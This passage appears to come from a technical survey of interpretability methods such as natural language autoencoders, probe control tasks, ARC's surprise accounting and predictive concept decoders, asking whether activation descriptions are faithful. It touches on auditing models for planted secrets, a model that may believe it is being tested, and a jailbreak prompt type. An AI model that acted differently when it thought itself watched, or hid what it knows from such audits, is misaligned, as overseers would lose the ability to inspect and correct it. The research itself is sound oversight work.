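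Results were less encouraging than for the secret words when the test was whether a hint had misled the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers repeated the last question without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the model's error. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether it had. Scores did not improve after the first 100 steps of training, and none of the changes that helped on other tests helped here. The paper suggests that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

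Interventions can show that an activation matters without showing that its description is correct. For example, Anthropic's interventions changed how often descriptions mentioned testing, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might represent only that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. In that case, the interventions would have the same effect if the model did not believe it was being tested.

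## Controls for what the reconstructor has learned

Two language models trained to translate activations into English and back can learn a lot that is unrelated to what the activations contain. Researchers who use probes to study networks faced a similar problem years earlier, and some of their remedies also apply to reconstructors.

### Control tasks and description length

A probe works in the opposite direction from a reconstructor. It takes an activation and predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech. If it predicts accurately, the network may represent parts of speech. But a large probe might only identify which word the activation came from and output that word's usual label, memorised in training.

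In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this with a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the network's training could have taught it these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points. Its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network, because the probe can learn random labels almost as well.

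In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring how much effort the probe needs. Suppose someone has the activations and we want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. We send a first block in a fixed code, both sides train the same probe on it, and we use that probe's predictions to shorten the next block. With K possible labels and S blocks ending at examples t₁ to t_S, the message has a length of

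L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Labels that are hard to learn make the message longer even if the probe gets them all right in the end. Another version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = E[−log₂ p(labels | activations)] + KL(β‖α)

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights chosen before training, β is the distribution after training, and E is an average over β.

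*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reframes ideas from the probing literature as conditions on what a network represents. The map from activations to contents must be simple, for example linear. For the network to have *learned* the contents, no equally simple map may recover them from the input. For instance, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of how countries relate to their capitals. If a network receives those counts as input, finding the same pattern in its activations is little evidence that the network learned it.

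### Applying them to reconstructors

A control task for a reconstructor would keep the activations and scramble the descriptions. For example, our earlier invented network represents whether a text is in French, is a question and is formal, and adds a fixed vector for each. The eight possible descriptions are equally common. We shuffle which description goes with which activation, refit the reconstructor, and test it on new texts.

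| Reconstructor | FVE, true descriptions | FVE, shuffled (average) | FVE, "French" and "question" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one vector per attribute | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Looks up each description in a table | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The additive reconstructor has a selectivity of 0.57. It scores above zero on shuffled descriptions because eight points have seven independent differences between them, and it can fit three of them. The lookup table has a selectivity of zero, so its perfect score is no evidence that the descriptions divide the activations correctly. But selectivity depends on how the labels group things and not on their names, so the swap changes neither reconstructor's score. Hewitt and Liang's control has the same limit, since a probe trained to call every noun a "verb" and every verb a "noun" would do as well as before.

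Description length can distinguish cases that selectivity does not. Suppose that both sides know the eight possible activations, so that naming one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and that a flexible reconstructor tries the additive rule before using a table. With true descriptions, it needs only four well-chosen examples, which take 12 bits. With shuffled descriptions, it may have to learn all eight separately, which takes up to 24 bits. The final FVE is 1 in both cases. The swapped labels again require the same number of bits as the true ones.

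A reconstructor that starts as a language model already associates "law" with courts. If the code counts only changes to its starting weights, true English should need a shorter code than relabelled English. How much shorter depends on the relabelling. Specifying a random reshuffling of a 50,000-word vocabulary takes about 700,000 bits, but specifying a swap of two words takes only about 30. These are minimums, and gradient descent may not find such a compact correction. Still, this test would be far better at detecting wholesale relabelling than at detecting a single swapped pair.

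Zhang and Turner trained one NLA starting from false summaries, which is close to a control task. After supervised training it performed much worse than the ordinary NLA, but reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the false summaries, which Claude wrote, kept the topic and usually the last word of the text. It still points to a problem that probes do not have, since the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks stay fixed. A verbalizer can turn bad descriptions into a code that its reconstructor can use, so a control task for an NLA would have to freeze the descriptions before fitting the reconstructor.

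Flow-NLA already partly uses the idea of description length, since its reward is a bound on how well the description predicts the activation. But the reward doesn't count how much the reconstructor must learn to read the descriptions, which would reveal a private code.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has a stricter standard for explanation. It views explaining a network as estimating the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks for trying this, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each.

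The score is called *surprise accounting*. Each time the explanation relies on a fact about the weights that could have been otherwise, it adds that fact's surprise, measured in bits, to the total. Noting that a weight is positive adds one bit. The total also includes any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC counts the network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

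The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network reads numbers x₀ to xₙ₋₁ one at a time and updates a hidden state h, which starts at zero:

h_new = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. At the end, a third matrix, W_oh, turns h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

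| Hidden neurons | Numbers in list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 1 error in 13,000 | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. A version that ARC wrote by hand shows how the smallest network works. When this version reads 3 and then 1, its hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2). The second neuron holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, and the output weights use this to give the second position a higher score. If the numbers come in the opposite order, the first neuron holds the difference instead.

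The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights are slightly off. Explaining it means checking the signs of ten weights and whether each of four is larger than 1, which takes 14 bits. Comparing two coefficients in each of four regions of possible inputs takes another 4 bits. In two further regions, the coefficients must be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds about 22 bits. The total is around 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimisation.

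The 432-parameter network is only partly understood. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons approximately compute. One keeps the largest number so far, with a delay of one step, and another keeps the latest increase in that maximum. The other three combine these with recent inputs. One of the three computes the maximum of the list minus the latest number, and the other two do the same but leave one number out of the list when taking the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

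ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99 per cent of the time. The handmade network does not explain the trained one, which has fewer neurons and makes more mistakes. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not match to anything in the handmade network, and the errors in the approximations grow as the neurons get more complicated.

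An explanation of this network would have to predict its 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC also uses an easier standard than surprise. The explanation's estimate has to match the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Testing the network on 10,000 random lists would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over versions of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC would consider meeting even this standard a major breakthrough.

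Surprise accounting discourages the use of a fitted translator, since a reconstructor with billions of weights would presumably add far more surprise than any short description could save. But the method does not test names either, because an estimate of accuracy need not contain any words. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right term for its approach.

### Readers that nobody fitted

Another safeguard is to use a model that never trained on the descriptions to read them. Paulo and Belrose used Llama for this, and Lek and colleagues used judge models. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* uses the model under study as the reader.

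Hewitt and his co-workers teach a language model a new word for a kind of answer. They freeze the model's weights and train only the vector for the word, so that prompts using it to request an answer produce responses like those in a set of examples. Then they ask the model what the word means. In *plug-in evaluation*, they replace the word in the prompt with the model's description and check whether the model behaves the same way.

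In an early experiment, the examples were very terse, one-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms of the new word, the model Gemma-3-4B gave "lack". The researchers took this for a failure until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe. The reply listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and ended with "Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone.

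So "lack" passed the test even though no English speaker would use it to mean "terse". Hewitt calls such words *machine-only synonyms*. Because the weights were frozen, the model and its reader could not have developed a new code together, as they do in the relabelling argument. But Gemma apparently already had associations with the word that people do not share. The word also worked to some extent on Gemini-2.5-Pro, so the association is not unique to Gemma, although Google makes both models.

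One could test an NLA in this way by prompting the target with its description and checking whether the target behaves as it did on the original prompt. The test would still favour descriptions that quote the original prompt, and these descriptions would reproduce the behaviour without explaining it.

### Anchoring on known cases

If researchers already know what a network represents in some cases, they can require an autoencoder to encode those cases in a prescribed way and hope that it encodes the rest similarly. Hoagy Cunningham proposed this on the Alignment Forum as a possible way to elicit latent knowledge.

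He tested the idea by training an autoencoder to compress strings of 2N binary digits into N numbers, with a penalty that encouraged those numbers to equal the first N digits. The numbers nearly matched those digits, but their small deviations encoded the remaining ones. To use invented values, if the first digit is 1, the first number might be 1.02 when one of the remaining digits is 1 and 0.98 when that digit is 0.

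To remove the hidden code, Cunningham trained eight autoencoders separately, froze their decoders, and trained a new encoder whose output went to a randomly chosen decoder for each batch. All the decoders read the first half in the prescribed way, so the new encoder quickly learned to transmit it. But one decoder might decode 1.02 as a hidden 1 and another as a hidden 0, so the decoders could not recover most of the hidden information. The method still worked when the penalty applied to fewer than one string in 50.

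A similar control for NLAs would train several verbalizer-reconstructor pairs from the same verified descriptions, then have each reconstructor work from the other verbalizers' text. If only one pair had swapped "law" and "sport", the reconstruction error would rise. A mistake in the verified descriptions would go undetected, because every pair would learn it. The usual training starts from Claude's summaries, which are guesses and would be a poor substitute for verified descriptions.

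Separate autoencoders can also share a code that isn't true. Cunningham notes that they may settle on the same encoding, one that people do not understand. The risk seems greater for NLAs than for his binary strings, since every verbalizer and reconstructor starts as a copy of the same language model and may share its odd associations, such as Gemma's with "lack". Cunningham also found the method hard to tune, and some set-ups failed even on this toy problem.

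### The verbalizer's own knowledge

Suppose the target processes a sentence about Alice, and a verbalizer given the resulting activation outputs "Alice comes from Brazil." The activation may represent her nationality, or it may represent only her name, with the verbalizer adding the country from what it learned in training.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that describe activations without rebuilding them. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no further training, while LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64 per cent with the language model Llama and Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. Llama also averaged 64 per cent when it received only the original text and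 the question, so these questions do not test whether a method reads anything from activations beyond the input text.

The researchers then wrote biographies of imaginary people and trained the target on them. In one set, the people's attributes fitted their names, and LIT identified their country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, accuracy fell to 3 per cent, although the target had learned the shuffled biographies. The verbalizer seems to have guessed from the names. When both the names and the attributes were invented words, neither method got any answers right.

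Millicent Li and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which is more informative. They taught the invented biographies to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the biographies' answers between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten values in the training data, but luck can't easily explain the 45 per cent for favourite foods.

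The failures to report the target's knowledge are harder to interpret, because in a later version of the experiment a linear probe also recovered the attributes only 18 to 38 per cent of the time. The activations may therefore not have contained much of the information.

The NLA tests with hinted secret words had a similar control, because the verbalizers had been trained on models that did not know the secret, but the audit of the altered Haiku 3.5 had no such control.

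A verbalizer that differs from its target will probably explain it less well, because models seem to be better at explaining themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. They rated each description from 0 to 100 by its similarity to an existing label, and measured how well the descriptions predicted when a vector would be active.

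| Model giving the explanation | Similarity to existing labels | Prediction score for full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained from scratch | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained in advance | 74 | 34 |

The last two rows suggest that much of the advantage comes from the encoding. The 70-billion-parameter model did badly when it had to learn to read the smaller model's vectors while learning to describe them, but much better when the researchers first trained a linear map between the two models' activations. The tie between the two small Llamas also fits this explanation.

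In a separate experiment, the model explaining the behaviour received only text, so the encoding cannot explain the result. The model had to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the new answer would be. After the same training, Qwen got both parts right 83 per cent of the time and Llama 58 per cent. This is better evidence that a model can use knowledge about itself that other models lack, but a later study of more varied behaviour found no such advantage.

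### Better than reading the prompt?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether NLA descriptions help anyone predict what a model will do. Its pipeline, CHIVE, finds puzzling responses in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that adds a random number to a minimum, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

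Karvonen and colleagues drew from these experiments a set of claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

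None of these tools improved its predictions for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions, and after another model searched overnight for better prompts and settings. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on Anthropic's NLAs, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result.

The descriptions influenced Opus, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled it or left out what mattered. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among the true claims, an NLA description contained an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

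The descriptions may still have been true, since a true description can repeat what is already in the transcript. It is also unclear how much better anyone could have done without running the edits. Planted secrets are easier for these tools because the secret appears in the activations but not in the prompt, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually visible in the prompt among many other things.

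Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four of Anthropic's published case studies, including the Russian replies and the ignored calculator result. They report that Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA still led researchers to the faulty training data, but that discovery is weaker evidence that the NLA read something from the activations that nobody could have inferred from the behaviour.

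### Training on prediction instead

If a good reconstruction is compatible with false descriptions, one could instead reward an interpreter for predicting what the model does.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues for this approach on the grounds that an assistant that succeeds at a suitable task, such as predicting the effects of interventions, must have learned something about the network's internals. Researchers then need a way to extract that knowledge in a form people can inspect.

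Vincent Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such a system for Llama-3.1-8B. An encoder scores each activation a against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 highest scores:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc holds the directions, b is a constant vector, and W_emb turns the remaining scores back into a vector. A decoder, a lightly fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives a′ but not the original activation. The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder to predict the next 16 tokens of web pages from Llama's activations on the previous 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

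Relabelling is harmless in this system. Swapping two concepts in both matrices does not change the output, and the concepts have no English names at that stage. A separate procedure names them later from the passages that activate them, so the names would move with the concepts. Those names can still be vague or wrong, but training does not reward the encoder for false ones. The decoder answers in English, and training compares its answers with labels based on how Llama behaves.

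The system could still learn a code that suits the decoder better than people. When Vincent Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a frozen sparse autoencoder, the decoder did poorly on questions about users. Yet when they added a known concept to Llama's activations, the sparse autoencoder found more directly relevant concepts than the trained encoder did. On one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful instructions), removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, so the 16 concepts that a person could have inspected lacked information the decoder needed.

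Prediction does not remove the confound of the verbalizer's knowledge either. The decoder learned to predict the real continuations of web pages, which it could do by working out what the text was about and relying on its own knowledge of language. Training it to match Llama's predictions instead gave slightly worse results.

The decoder's answers about Llama's reasons are the hardest to check. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description mentions legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. Legal concepts would probably be active whatever the reason for refusing, since the requests were for things like robbing a bank, but the researchers treat this activity as independent support for the decoder's answers. The decoder's account of why Llama answers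 that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 has better support, because it mentioned dates about 30 per cent of the time and earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested training on prediction, using CHIVE's data. They trained two Qwen models to predict whether edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, but they did not clearly beat Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Models trained on data about a different model predicted that model's behaviour as well as it predicted its own, so the study found no evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

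Training the Qwen models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a planted hint had determined its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. Explanations of other behaviour helped weak models predict what Qwen would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.
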